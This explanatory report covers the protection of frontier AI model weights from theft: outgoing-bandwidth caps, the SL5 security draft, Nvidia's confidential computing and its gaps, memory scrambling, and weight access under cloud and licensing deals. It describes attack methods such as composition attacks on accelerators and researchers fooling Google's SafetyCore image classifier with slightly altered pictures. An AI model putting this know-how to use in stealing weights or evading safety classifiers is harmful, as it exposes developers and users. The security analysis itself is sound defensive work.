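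A very low cap is impossible for a cluster that serves a popular product. Suppose the cluster produces a million tokens (word fragments) per second for customers, at four bytes each. The answers alone then need 32 Mbit/s, which is enough to send out the full terabyte in about three days. A thief couldn't use all of that bandwidth, because customers would notice if their answers turned into noise. Hiding the file in a tenth of the traffic would take 29 days, or about four days with compression.

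The defender can also compress the model's output. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 needs at most about 17 bits. Encoding tokens this way would by itself reduce the cluster's output to 17 Mbit/s. They shrank the text to about 3% of its original size by having a model rewrite each answer more briefly and then compressing the result. At that ratio the cluster would need roughly 1 Mbit/s, and stealing the terabyte would again take about three months. But customers would get the shorter answers, and machines outside the enclave would have to run a smaller model to decompress them.

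Rinberg and colleagues also tried a much more extreme method, in which a small model attempts a problem and then asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions. Only the ten answers need to cross the boundary. On grade-school mathematics problems that the small model had failed and the stronger one could solve, the small model solved 23% with this method. However, it solved 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from working through the problem again, not from the stronger model's answers. The method is interesting for enclaves, but it can't yet replace sending the full answer.

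Internal research clusters are much easier to seal. If 500 researchers each read 50 tokens a second, the cluster needs to send out 0.8 Mbit/s in total, and that output goes only to the isolated network around the enclave. A thief who got the weights out of the enclave would still have to get them out of that network.

This advantage shrinks if a company's own AI agents produce most of the traffic, because thousands of them could generate as much text as paying customers do. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and releasing only the results. Alternatively, the strongest model could send out a short plan for weaker models to follow.

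### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to set the cap based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, and they list the right threshold among their open questions.

A bigger problem is that the draft could prevent developers from training one model across several sites. Machines that train together have to exchange updates, which can be as large as the model itself, and under the draft anything above the cap has to travel on a physical drive. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites synchronise once a day. Drives could carry enough data, since one terabyte delivered daily averages 93 Mbit/s, but ordinary training needs exchanges far more often than once a day. Regular deliveries would also give a thief another way to get weights out, with only people and encryption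 guarding the drives. The draft would relax this restriction if someone showed that long-distance links can withstand a state attacker, but it leaves open whether even several encryption devices in a row are enough.

Thiergart and colleagues also think developers may need the government's help to vet job candidates, because a private company can interview references and search public records but can't check intelligence files. No one has a reliable way to detect malicious content in training data, so the staging area delays an attack that uses such content but may not stop it. Accelerators with all the required security features may not be available in time either.

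### What developers say about their own security

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections (ASL-3). When it introduced them in May 2025, it described two-person authorisation for access to weights and early limits on outgoing bandwidth, so some of the ideas in the SL5 draft are already in use in a milder form. Anthropic also plans "moonshot R&D for security" against the best-resourced attackers.

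Its recommendation for the industry is stronger. Once models can help a well-resourced team develop novel chemical or biological weapons, or can dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security roughly at SL4. It won't commit to reaching that level alone, because it believes that if a developer paused to improve its defences, less careful companies with weaker ones would pull ahead and set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that this is a change from earlier versions of the policy, which committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expects from future models, which implies that by its own account the industry should now be at about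 SL4.

Other developers have promised less in the past. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* criticised Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI's for naming no specific security measures for models that could make chemical or biological terrorism more likely. Sella Nevo, who wrote the paper, led RAND's 2024 study and so has a stake in its scale, but SL2 by definition isn't meant to stop insiders or organised crime.

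As of early December 2026, no theft of weights from a leading closed developer appears to have been publicly confirmed. The known losses are leaks of models that developers had already shared with outsiders, which did not require breaking into the developers' systems. Meta gave the weights of its Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, and someone put them online within days. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models.

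The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the defences work. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A thief also has no reason to announce the theft, and the developer may not notice it because copying leaves the original in place.

### AI could make skilled attack cheaper

RAND's scale of attackers assumes that skill costs money. An amateur on the scale has $1,000 and little expertise, while a team that can find new flaws in well-defended software costs far more. AI models could weaken the link between money and skill.

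Nevo expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with few resources. Defenders can use the same tools, but he thinks they will adopt them more slowly. An attacker can use a new tool on an existing flaw immediately, while a company often has to evaluate the tool, get approvals and coordinate its installation on important systems first.

A thief who breaks in still has to move a huge file past people who are watching for it. Even so, if Nevo is right, a developer that chose SL2 or SL3 because it expected only moderately skilled attackers may have to reconsider.

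Cheaper attacks would also change which defences are worth paying for. Defences that depend on attackers not finding a flaw lose value as flaws become cheaper to find. A hardware limit on bandwidth keeps more of its value, because a more skilled attacker can compress the weights further but can't send data faster than the hardware allows. Two-person approval also keeps more of its value, as long as the software that enforces it remains secure.

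### Can anyone stop a top state operation?

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed more about whether security measures can stop the most capable attackers than about anything at the lower levels. Some thought that SL3 measures, done well, would be enough against every attacker. Others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic (2026) cited that judgement when it announced its revised policy.

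The pessimists' main argument is that such an attacker needs to find only one gap, which could be any of 38 kinds. It can spend years looking, use flaws unknown to the public, and threaten employees as well as hack their laptops. Developers must let hundreds of staff and millions of customers use the same model every day. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen staff to have access to the weights, but others thought that was unworkable.

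Nevo is more optimistic, but only if the government takes part. He proposes a US programme lasting two to three years, starting with small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them, followed by full-scale secure data centres. These centres would belong to the government and cost tens of billions of dollars. He concedes that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against the most capable states. He also doubts that companies will pay for such protection, because much of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model would fall on other people.

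The experts also had what RAND calls a "heated debate" about limiting outgoing data. Some thought it was an excellent defence that would barely disturb legitimate work, and others thought it was ineffective and harmful. The arithmetic above suggests that each side is right about a different kind of system. A tight cap suits a research enclave with a few hundred users better than a cluster with millions of customers. For such clusters, RAND hopes for a sealed hardware module that can run a model but can't output its weights, though it knew of no working example in 2024.

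Some experts would rather deter attackers. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders and specialists to rank what the field should work on. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, but not deterrence. The ranking fits Gekker and colleagues' view that no single company can handle threats from states. But a government has to know who stole the weights before it can respond. Brown and colleagues found that a hidden watermark in the weights is a cheap and fairly robust way to show where a stolen copy came from, but someone has to find the copy first.

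Even if SL5 is achievable, developers may reach it late. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029 because secure buildings and new chips take years to plan. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the current path, AI systems will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

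## Can the chip itself protect the weights?

Developers can encrypt weights while they are stored on a drive or sent across a network. But an accelerator has to decrypt them to run the model, because computing on encrypted numbers is far too slow for a large model. Without further protection, whoever controls the server can then copy the weights from memory. That could be the data centre's staff if the developer rents its machines, or an attacker who takes over a server inside the developer's own weight enclave.

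The main defence so far is confidential computing, which uses hardware features to keep code and data encrypted and isolated from the machine's owner while the code runs. The leaders and specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it the fourth most important priority for AI security.

### From a key in the chip to decrypted weights

Nvidia sold the first commercial accelerators with confidential computing, starting with its Hopper generation and the H100 chip. The company leaves many technical details unpublished, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works from patents, public documents and experiments on an H100. A developer that wants to load secret weights onto such a chip goes through roughly these steps:

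1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a secret key into the chip. Every chip has a different key, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it.
2. When the server starts, the accelerator checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) and refuses to run anything unsigned.
3. The developer starts a confidential virtual machine on the host processor, the ordinary CPU that feeds data to the accelerator. This is a self-contained software computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so the server's owner can't read it. The virtual machine and the accelerator agree on shared encryption keys.
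4. The virtual machine asks the accelerator for an attestation, a signed statement of which hardware and firmware are running. The statement contains hashes, short fingerprints that change if the firmware or its settings change. Software in the virtual machine compares them with reference values from Nvidia and checks that the signature comes from a genuine Nvidia chip.
5. If everything matches, the developer's key server, which can be in another building, releases the key that decrypts the weights. A careful developer first demands an attestation from the virtual machine too.
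6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with the keys it shares with the accelerator, and passes them on. The accelerator decrypts them in a protected part of its own memory, which the host can't read. Results leave the accelerator in encrypted form.

A technician who attaches a recording device to the connection between the host processor and the accelerator captures only encrypted data. If the technician tampers with the firmware instead, either the chip does not run it or the attestation fails, and the developer's server does not release the key.

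Attestation identifies the firmware and its settings, but it doesn't show that the developer's own program handles the weights safely, so someone still has to review that program.

### Protecting a group of chips

A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, and the accelerators that share it constantly exchange data, so the links between them need protection too. Nvidia has extended this protection gradually, according to its white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and its product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*.

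| Generation | Accelerators in one protected group | Links between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | One, or eight in a server | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | One to eight | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 in a rack, with 36 host processors | Inside the protected area |

A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs at least two. A rack of 72 accelerators has plenty of room for such a model, but training one can take many thousands of chips. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that Nvidia's confidential computing doesn't encrypt the network between racks, and warn that a single machine without the feature breaks the protection for the whole group. A developer can encrypt traffic between racks by other means, but has to arrange this itself.

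Features can also reach customers after the chips do. The August 2025 version of the white paper describes the encrypted eight-accelerator mode for Blackwell, but Nvidia's (2025) release notes from the same month list Blackwell only for single-accelerator use.

Estimates of how much confidential computing slows models down vary. Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 10–20% extra delay and think this is why most models still run without it. Nvidia found minimal overhead when it ran the Qwen 3.5 model on Blackwell. Newer hardware may explain some of the difference, but Nvidia also has an interest in reporting a low figure.

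### What Nvidia's protection leaves out

Thiergart and colleagues judge that even Blackwell falls short of what SL5 requires. One reason is that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on protections in the host processor, which is made by Intel or AMD. The virtual machine on that processor holds the weights before the accelerator receives them, and it can configure the accelerator. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine therefore doesn't need to defeat the accelerator's defences. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections in Intel and AMD processors, sometimes with physical access to the machine.

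Nvidia's design also tries to stop only basic physical attacks, such as a device that spies on the connection to the host. The weights are unencrypted in the accelerator's memory because the chip has to read them constantly at full speed, so only access rules protect them there. Gu and colleagues think that opening a chip's packaging and reading what is inside is difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That may stop a criminal with one stolen server, but a state agency could buy a hundred identical chips and practise. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want accelerators that detect tampering and can erase sensitive data in response.

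This gap matters because confidential computing is most useful on rented machines, which are in someone else's physical possession. In a developer's own guarded building, locks and two-person rules already make it hard for an attacker to get hours of physical access to a server.

Approved code can also leak weights. Suppose one ordinary signed operation copies a block of memory and another sends a block of memory to the host. An attacker who controls the order of operations could run them in sequence to send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two defences. The accelerator's firmware could allow operations to run only in an approved sequence. Or the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify in advance that no combination of them leaks anything. Merging requires no help from the chip maker, but it may make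 the developer's software harder to build.

Outsiders also have trouble checking Nvidia's work. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers, which are small storage locations for settings and status information. With confidential computing switched on, 99.78% of the registers returned zero, which suggests that the chip hides most of them. But 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains what each one does. The researchers also found that the H100 encrypts the content of its management commands but leaves most of the accompanying data readable. The host can follow the progress of those commands and might be able to repeat or drop some of them. The team reported its findings to Nvidia. None of them comes close to exposing a model's weights, but a customer cannot easily rule out more serious problems in the closed parts of the system.

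### Designs that rely on less

*Ascend-CC* (2024) is a research design in which a developer does not have to trust the host processor. It is built on the Ascend 910A, an accelerator from the Chinese company Huawei, and is designed for the case where an attacker controls the host. The accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can reach, and its firmware verifies the sequence of tasks, which also helps against composition attacks.

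The SL5 draft has a similar requirement. The accelerator would have to cut off the host's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there, and encrypt the results before restoring access. An attacker with full control of the host would then see only encrypted weights. The accelerators would also have to verify each other's identity directly, without relying on the host.

Ascend-CC reports tests on generative AI models and concludes that its design is practical. The design is still a prototype on an older chip, and a US laboratory is unlikely to buy Huawei accelerators, so it would need Nvidia or another supplier to build the same idea into a different chip.

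The secure weight module, the sealed device that RAND hopes for, would prevent even approved software from reading out the weights, because it would have no command for doing so. Confidential computing lets every program that the developer approves use the weights, so one badly written program could leak them. Gekker and colleagues describe the module as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware, so it should also withstand an attacker with physical access to it.

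Such a module would probably suit a finished model that serves customers. Researchers who train a model further, or study how it works internally, need to read and change the weights, which the module would prevent. They would still need an ordinary enclave.

### A model built into the silicon

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has built a model's weights permanently into a chip, mainly to make the model faster and cheaper to run. Its first product, the HC1, contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. According to a February 2026 article by CNX Software, a hardware news site, the HC1 is about ten times as fast as a chip from Cerebras, a maker of unusually fast AI hardware. It also uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build.

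The HC1 has no secret weights to protect, because anyone can download Llama 3.1. But if a developer built a closed model into a chip the same way, a thief who broke into the server could not copy the weights from a file or read them from memory. Recovering them would probably mean taking the chip apart and tracing its circuits. The thief could also steal the chip itself, which would be a working copy of the model.

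The approach would also give the weights to more companies. The chip's designers need them to draw the circuits, and the factory receives them as part of the design, so a developer that now worries about its cloud host would have to trust a chip factory with the whole model.

Building weights into a chip also makes it harder to use new or large models. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that the HC1 can run only the model built into it, and that model, Llama 3.1, was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip in February 2026. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, presumes that each new model takes a long time to build in. Customers can adjust the chip's behaviour with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, but a developer would have to protect secret adapters like any other file. At the HC1's density, a trillion-parameter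 model would need about 125 chips. For now, the approach looks more useful for small models that rarely change than for the expensive ones that developers most want to protect.

### When the attacker owns the device

Developers already put some small models on customers' phones. This keeps the user's data on the device and avoids the delay of contacting a server, but it gives the phone's owner unlimited time with the model. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) examines the consequences for SafetyCore, an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024 to let apps detect sensitive images. Google's Messages app uses it to blur pictures that may contain nudity.

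The researchers found the model on a Google Pixel 6 as an unencrypted file in a standard format. Google had stored the weights at reduced precision to save space, but the file also contained the information needed to approximately restore their original values. Using the model, the researchers altered harmless pictures very slightly so that Messages blurred them. The same technique could make the app miss pictures it should blur. All Android phones share the same model, so work done on one phone applies to all of them.

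Encrypting the file would have slowed the researchers down, but it wouldn't have been enough. The phone has to decrypt the model to run it, and someone with full control of the phone can capture it at that point. All three authors work for Skyld AI, which sells protection for AI models on devices, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. But the basic point is hard to dispute, and it applies to any model on hardware that can't prevent its owner from reading protected data. A developer that ships a model this way should assume that determined people will extract it, in some cases lawfully.

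### Scrambling the weights in memory

Developers can use software to make a stolen copy of a chip's memory less useful, without waiting for new chips. CloakLM, built by Jain and colleagues, does this by rearranging the weights inside an accelerator's memory. Standard software loads a model's layers in order and stores each one in long, unbroken stretches, which makes the model fast to load but also makes a raw copy of the memory easy to interpret.

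CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters them across memory in two-megabyte pages. The accelerator keeps an index of their locations, so the model runs normally, but a thief who copies only the raw memory doesn't get the index. CloakLM also fills the connection between the host and the accelerator with meaningless traffic, which leaves less bandwidth for copying data out.

Jain and colleagues tested this on models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. They first copied the memory of an unprotected server and tried to rebuild the model by reordering the pieces until it gave a known correct answer. This worked within about eight hours for models of up to 11 gigabytes. With CloakLM running, they could not rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in the same time, because its 32 pages of memory can be ordered in about 3 × 10³⁵ ways. The extra traffic also increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes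 from 45 seconds to over eight minutes.

CloakLM added little delay. Loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and each shuffle of the pages took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator. Once the model was running, the team measured no slowdown in individual steps, and overall speed stayed stable as long as CloakLM reshuffled no more than once every 1,500 steps.

These results come from a fairly simple attack. A thief with a copy of the memory can work on it for months instead of eight hours, and doesn't have to try every order. Pages from the same layer, for example, may be statistically similar, and the team didn't test an attack that looks for such patterns. CloakLM also depends on a trustworthy host operating system, because an attacker who controls it can read the index and undo the scrambling. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft more expensive, and they present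 CloakLM as an addition to confidential computing.

### Buying security years ahead

Most of the stronger protections have to be built into the chip, so a developer can't add them to chips it already owns. Chip makers settle a design before tape-out, when they send it to the factory. After that they can still change the firmware, but they can't add a tamper sensor or an encryption circuit. Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise developers to approach chip makers while the architecture is still under discussion, and to write the security features into the purchase contract.

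Nvidia's record gives an idea of how long it takes to build security into chips. By Nvidia's account, its Volta chips, released in 2017, could check that nobody had altered their firmware. The next two generations, Turing and Ampere, added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. Hopper added attestation of the start-up process in 2022, but confidential computing wasn't generally available until February 2024. Encrypted links between accelerators took another generation. Chips that will be in data centres by 2028 or 2029, the SL5 Task Force's target, are probably in design already or will be soon.

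Buyers also have limited bargaining power. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia had about 92% of the accelerator market in 2025. If Nvidia decides protection against physical attack isn't worth the cost, developers have few other suppliers to turn to. The largest developers have more influence because Nvidia wants their orders, and those that help design their own chips can ask for any protection they are willing to pay for. Smaller developers depend on the big customers wanting the same protections. Governments could add to the demand, since a chip that can prove its identity may also help them enforce export rules.

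Under the draft, the developer would test a sample of the chips when they arrive. The tests would check that the host can't read protected memory, that the attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They might not reveal a back door added in the factory, which Thiergart and colleagues warn could bypass every other protection in the chip.

### One trusted supplier or several?

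A developer that uses only Nvidia accelerators relies on Nvidia at every stage of attestation. The company puts the key in the chip, signs the firmware, issues the certificates, supplies the reference values and runs the online service that reports whether a certificate is still valid. If an attacker stole Nvidia's signing keys, or a government forced the company to sign altered firmware, a malicious version could pass all the checks, which would expose every customer at the same time.

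The SL5 draft recommends a diverse supply base where feasible, but how much this helps keep the weights secret depends on how the products are combined. The draft puts two encryption devices in a row on each link between sites, so an attacker has to break both. Accelerators from two suppliers, however, usually work side by side, each with its own copy of the weights, so an attacker has to break only one.

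Suppose each supplier's product has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent. With two encryption devices in a row, the chance that both have a serious flaw is 1%. With two kinds of accelerator side by side, the chance that at least one has a serious flaw is 19%, almost double the risk of using a single kind. The developer's security staff also have to understand both kinds of accelerator, which are complicated and may be poorly documented.

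A second supplier also gives the developer more bargaining power when asking for security features, and keeps some models running if the first supplier's chips have a flaw that takes months to fix. But a second supplier gives little protection against sabotage in the factory, because nearly all AI accelerators rely on TSMC's technology, whoever designs them.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the most valuable weights on the accelerator with the best protection and run less sensitive models on the others. The developer can also add defences that don't depend on the accelerator's maker. For instance, the hardware limit on data leaving a weight enclave still works even if an attacker can read everything inside the chip.

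## What do cloud hosts, chip partners and licensees get to hold?

Weight enclaves, two-person rules and limits on outgoing data are easiest to enforce in a building the developer controls, but many copies of leading models run in buildings someone else owns. Sometimes the developer only rents the machines, and sometimes it also gives another company the weights file so that company can sell access to the model or run it on its own premises. The table compares six common arrangements. In it, "host" means the computer that runs the model. Contracts vary, and companies publish few of them in full.

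| Arrangement | Who holds the file | Who controls the host | What the contract usually allows | If the relationship ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own data centre | The developer | The developer, often with a hired operator | Staff use the model under the developer's rules | Leased equipment goes back, after the developer wipes it |
| Rented machines | The developer, on someone else's drives | The cloud company has the hardware, the developer the software | The cloud company runs and bills for the machines | The developer deletes its files and moves |
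| Partner cloud serves the model | The partner | The partner | The partner sells access to the model | The partner must delete its copy, and the developer has to trust that it did |
| Customer's site | The customer | The customer, unless the hardware is sealed | The customer uses the model internally | The customer deletes the model or returns the machine |
| Device | Every owner of the device | The owner | The owner uses the model through an app | Updates stop, but copies remain |
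| Open release | Anyone | Anyone | Whatever the licence permits, often almost anything | The developer can't recall the copies |

### From the developer's building to everyone's

Even a developer's "own" data centre may belong mostly to other companies. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a plan called Anthropic Direct in its registration statement, which US companies must file before selling shares to the public. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with about $321.4 billion of leases it had signed but that hadn't started.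 A landlord that doesn't sell AI models has less reason than Google to study Anthropic's work, but its technicians still have physical access to the servers.

On rented machines, the developer controls the software, while the cloud company controls the hardware and the connections between machines. Jain and colleagues argue that this puts a finished model at greater risk than one still in training. During training, the weights keep changing and stay in a few closely managed clusters. Once training ends, identical copies can sit unchanged in many data centres, some shared with other customers, so an attacker can collect fragments over time and piece them together. A developer that encrypts its files can destroy the keys when it leaves, which makes any copy forgotten on the cloud company's drives useless.

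The risk rises when the cloud company serves the model itself, since its engineers then have to install and update the file. It rises again when the model is installed at a customer's site. Since 2025, Google has sold Gemini, its family of models, for installation in customers' own data centres, including ones with no internet connection. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Los Alamos is used to guarding secrets, but an ordinary corporate customer may not be. An employee of one such customer leaked a Mistral model. The developer can insist on confidential computing, but the customer still has the machine and plenty of time to try to extract the model.

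Developers usually put only small models on devices. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers store the weights at lower precision and remove less important ones so that the model fits. A phone owner who extracts the file therefore gets a much weaker model than the developer's best.

### Claude on three clouds

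Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Each also rents computing power to Anthropic, owns part of the company and develops competing models. According to the filing quoted in Rijo (2026), *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, Anthropic contracts directly with customers for these sales and pays each cloud company a fee.

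A cloud company that sells access to a model may or may not hold its weights. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting access to models, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software and keeps it in accounts that the developer can't enter. The developer therefore can't read customers' questions, but Amazon holds a working copy of the model. By contrast, when Microsoft began offering Claude in November 2025, the model ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure and Microsoft handled access and billing, according to Anthropic's documentation.

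In a filing reported by Forlini, Anthropic lists its suppliers among the risks to its business, warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into its operations. A cloud company can learn something about Anthropic's plans without seeing the weights or any other file, for example if Anthropic doubles its order for a particular chip.

The contracts also make it expensive to leave a supplier. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) adds that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. If Anthropic came to distrust a supplier's security without such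 a breach, it could move its weights elsewhere but would probably still owe the money.

SpaceXAI, which develops the rival model Grok, rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic on looser terms. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. That is plenty of time to delete a file of a terabyte or two, but very little time to replace the computing capacity, which Zinner estimates will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all of it.

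The suppliers' shares give them less control than the size of their holdings suggests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock, held mainly by strategic business partners, that carries no vote except where the law requires one. So Google and Amazon profit if Anthropic does well, but they can't use these shares to elect a board that would give them more access to its work.

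### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and research

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and has unusually broad rights to what it makes. OpenAI (2025) published a summary of new terms in October 2025, which treat finished models differently from the knowledge behind them:

- Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.
- Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, last through 2030 at the latest. They end sooner if an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most valuable work.
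- Architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning a model don't count as research, and Microsoft keeps its rights to them.

With the weights, the architecture and that code, Microsoft can run a model and adapt it to new purposes without OpenAI's help. It would still have trouble building the next model if it didn't know how OpenAI prepared the data and trained the model from scratch. The terms protect the methods better than the finished models, at least after 2030. This makes sense if the methods stay valuable longer than any one model.

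Models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research count as research. If OpenAI keeps its strongest model for internal use, Microsoft's rights to that model could end earlier than its rights to the weaker models OpenAI sells. This could matter a lot if developers start to gain more from using their best models internally than from selling them, as the SL5 Task Force expects.

A licensee's rights can also limit what the developer does with its own model. Under the October terms, OpenAI gained the right to release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria and to develop some products with other companies. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property for this before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to computing thresholds well above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of the time.

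The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI can serve all its products on any cloud. The announcement doesn't mention the research rights, so outsiders can't tell whether the 2030 limit and the AGI panel still apply. Neither summary covers what Microsoft must do with its copies when the licence ends, and even if it deleted the files, its engineers would remember how the models work.

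OpenAI had already begun to spread its business across several cloud providers. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to run services on Google's cloud. In February 2026, Amazon Web Services became the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Using several hosts, like using several chip suppliers, gives a developer more bargaining power, but a thief then has to breach only the least secure host.

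### Gemini inside Apple's products

Rijo notes that Apple has no disclosed stake in Anthropic and uses Google's Gemini for its assistant Siri. In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced a multi-year deal to build the next generation of Apple's own models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. They said Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of locked-down servers.

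The statement did not specify who holds which weights. The Information, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that Apple has full access to Gemini in its own data centres and can use it to train smaller models that fit on its devices. If so, Google has licensed Apple to distil Gemini, which most developers forbid their customers to do with their models. Google could still take back or switch off the large model when the deal ends, but taking back what Apple's smaller models had learned would be much harder. The contract therefore has to settle in advance whether Apple may keep using and improving those smaller models.

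Apple is a safer licensee than most because it has its own reasons to guard the servers and a lot to lose in a lawsuit. But it is also one of the few companies with the money and engineers to become a serious competitor later.

### Chips designed with a supplier

A developer can help design a chip without handing over any weights, but it has to tell its partner which calculations it wants to speed up, at what precision, and how much memory and communication they need. Because chips take years to design, these requirements describe models that the developer hasn't built yet.

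OpenAI and the US chip company Broadcom announced such a project in October 2025, for ten gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI designs and Broadcom helps to develop and deploy. OpenAI said it could build what it had learned from developing its models into the hardware. Broadcom's engineers will presumably learn some of this, and Broadcom also works with Google on its TPU chips. Broadcom can keep the two teams apart, but OpenAI can hardly check what they discuss. Microsoft may also see part of the design, because its October 2025 terms with OpenAI let it keep its rights to the company's intellectual property on data-centre hardware.

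Anthropic has worked with Amazon's chip designers on Trainium since 2024, and its engineers write some of the low-level code that runs on the chips. This gives Anthropic some influence over a chip it doesn't own. Amazon can sell the improved chip to Anthropic's competitors unless its contract with Anthropic forbids it.

Broadcom also leases chips to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of rent. The published copies of these contracts omit many commercial details, such as the price of a group of chips. US securities rules allow a company to black out terms that it treats as confidential and that aren't material to investors, so a developer can go public without fully disclosing its supply arrangements.

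### Frontier models in the Gulf

Hosting a model abroad brings it within reach of another government, which can change the law, order a local company to cooperate or send people into the data center. The Gulf states attract AI companies because they have cheap energy and a lot of money to invest.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42, a local AI company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, would build it, and OpenAI and the US company Oracle would operate it. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it was using chips it had shipped to the United Arab Emirates to provide access to models from OpenAI and others. American operators would control the software in both cases, but people in the country can get physically close to the machines. Reuters reported in 2024 that Microsoft had considered keeping the chips and weights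 in a "vault within a vault", a separate area with restricted entry.

Supporters of these projects argue that the Gulf states will build AI data centres anyway, and that the US will have more influence if those centres use American chips and models rather than Chinese ones. In a 2025 memo to staff that *Wired* published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to large training clusters in the Gulf because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments control over part of the AI supply chain. He was still willing to seek investment from the region.

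A training cluster holds more secrets than one that only serves a finished model, because it also needs the training data and code. A developer can reduce the risk further by keeping its strongest models in its home country and serving Gulf customers from there. The extra distance adds perhaps a tenth of a second, which few people would notice in a chat. This doesn't work for customers whose government requires their data to stay in the country, and they are often the ones who most want a local data centre.

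War also threatens such sites. Amazon reported in March 2026 that drones had struck two of its data centres in the UAE. A developer that hosts a model there needs a plan for the drives in a damaged building as well as for the lost capacity.

### The contractor and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because the model was so good at hacking. Later that month Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to it. They reportedly used the access of someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor and guessed the model's online address. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's environment and had found no sign that its own systems were affected.

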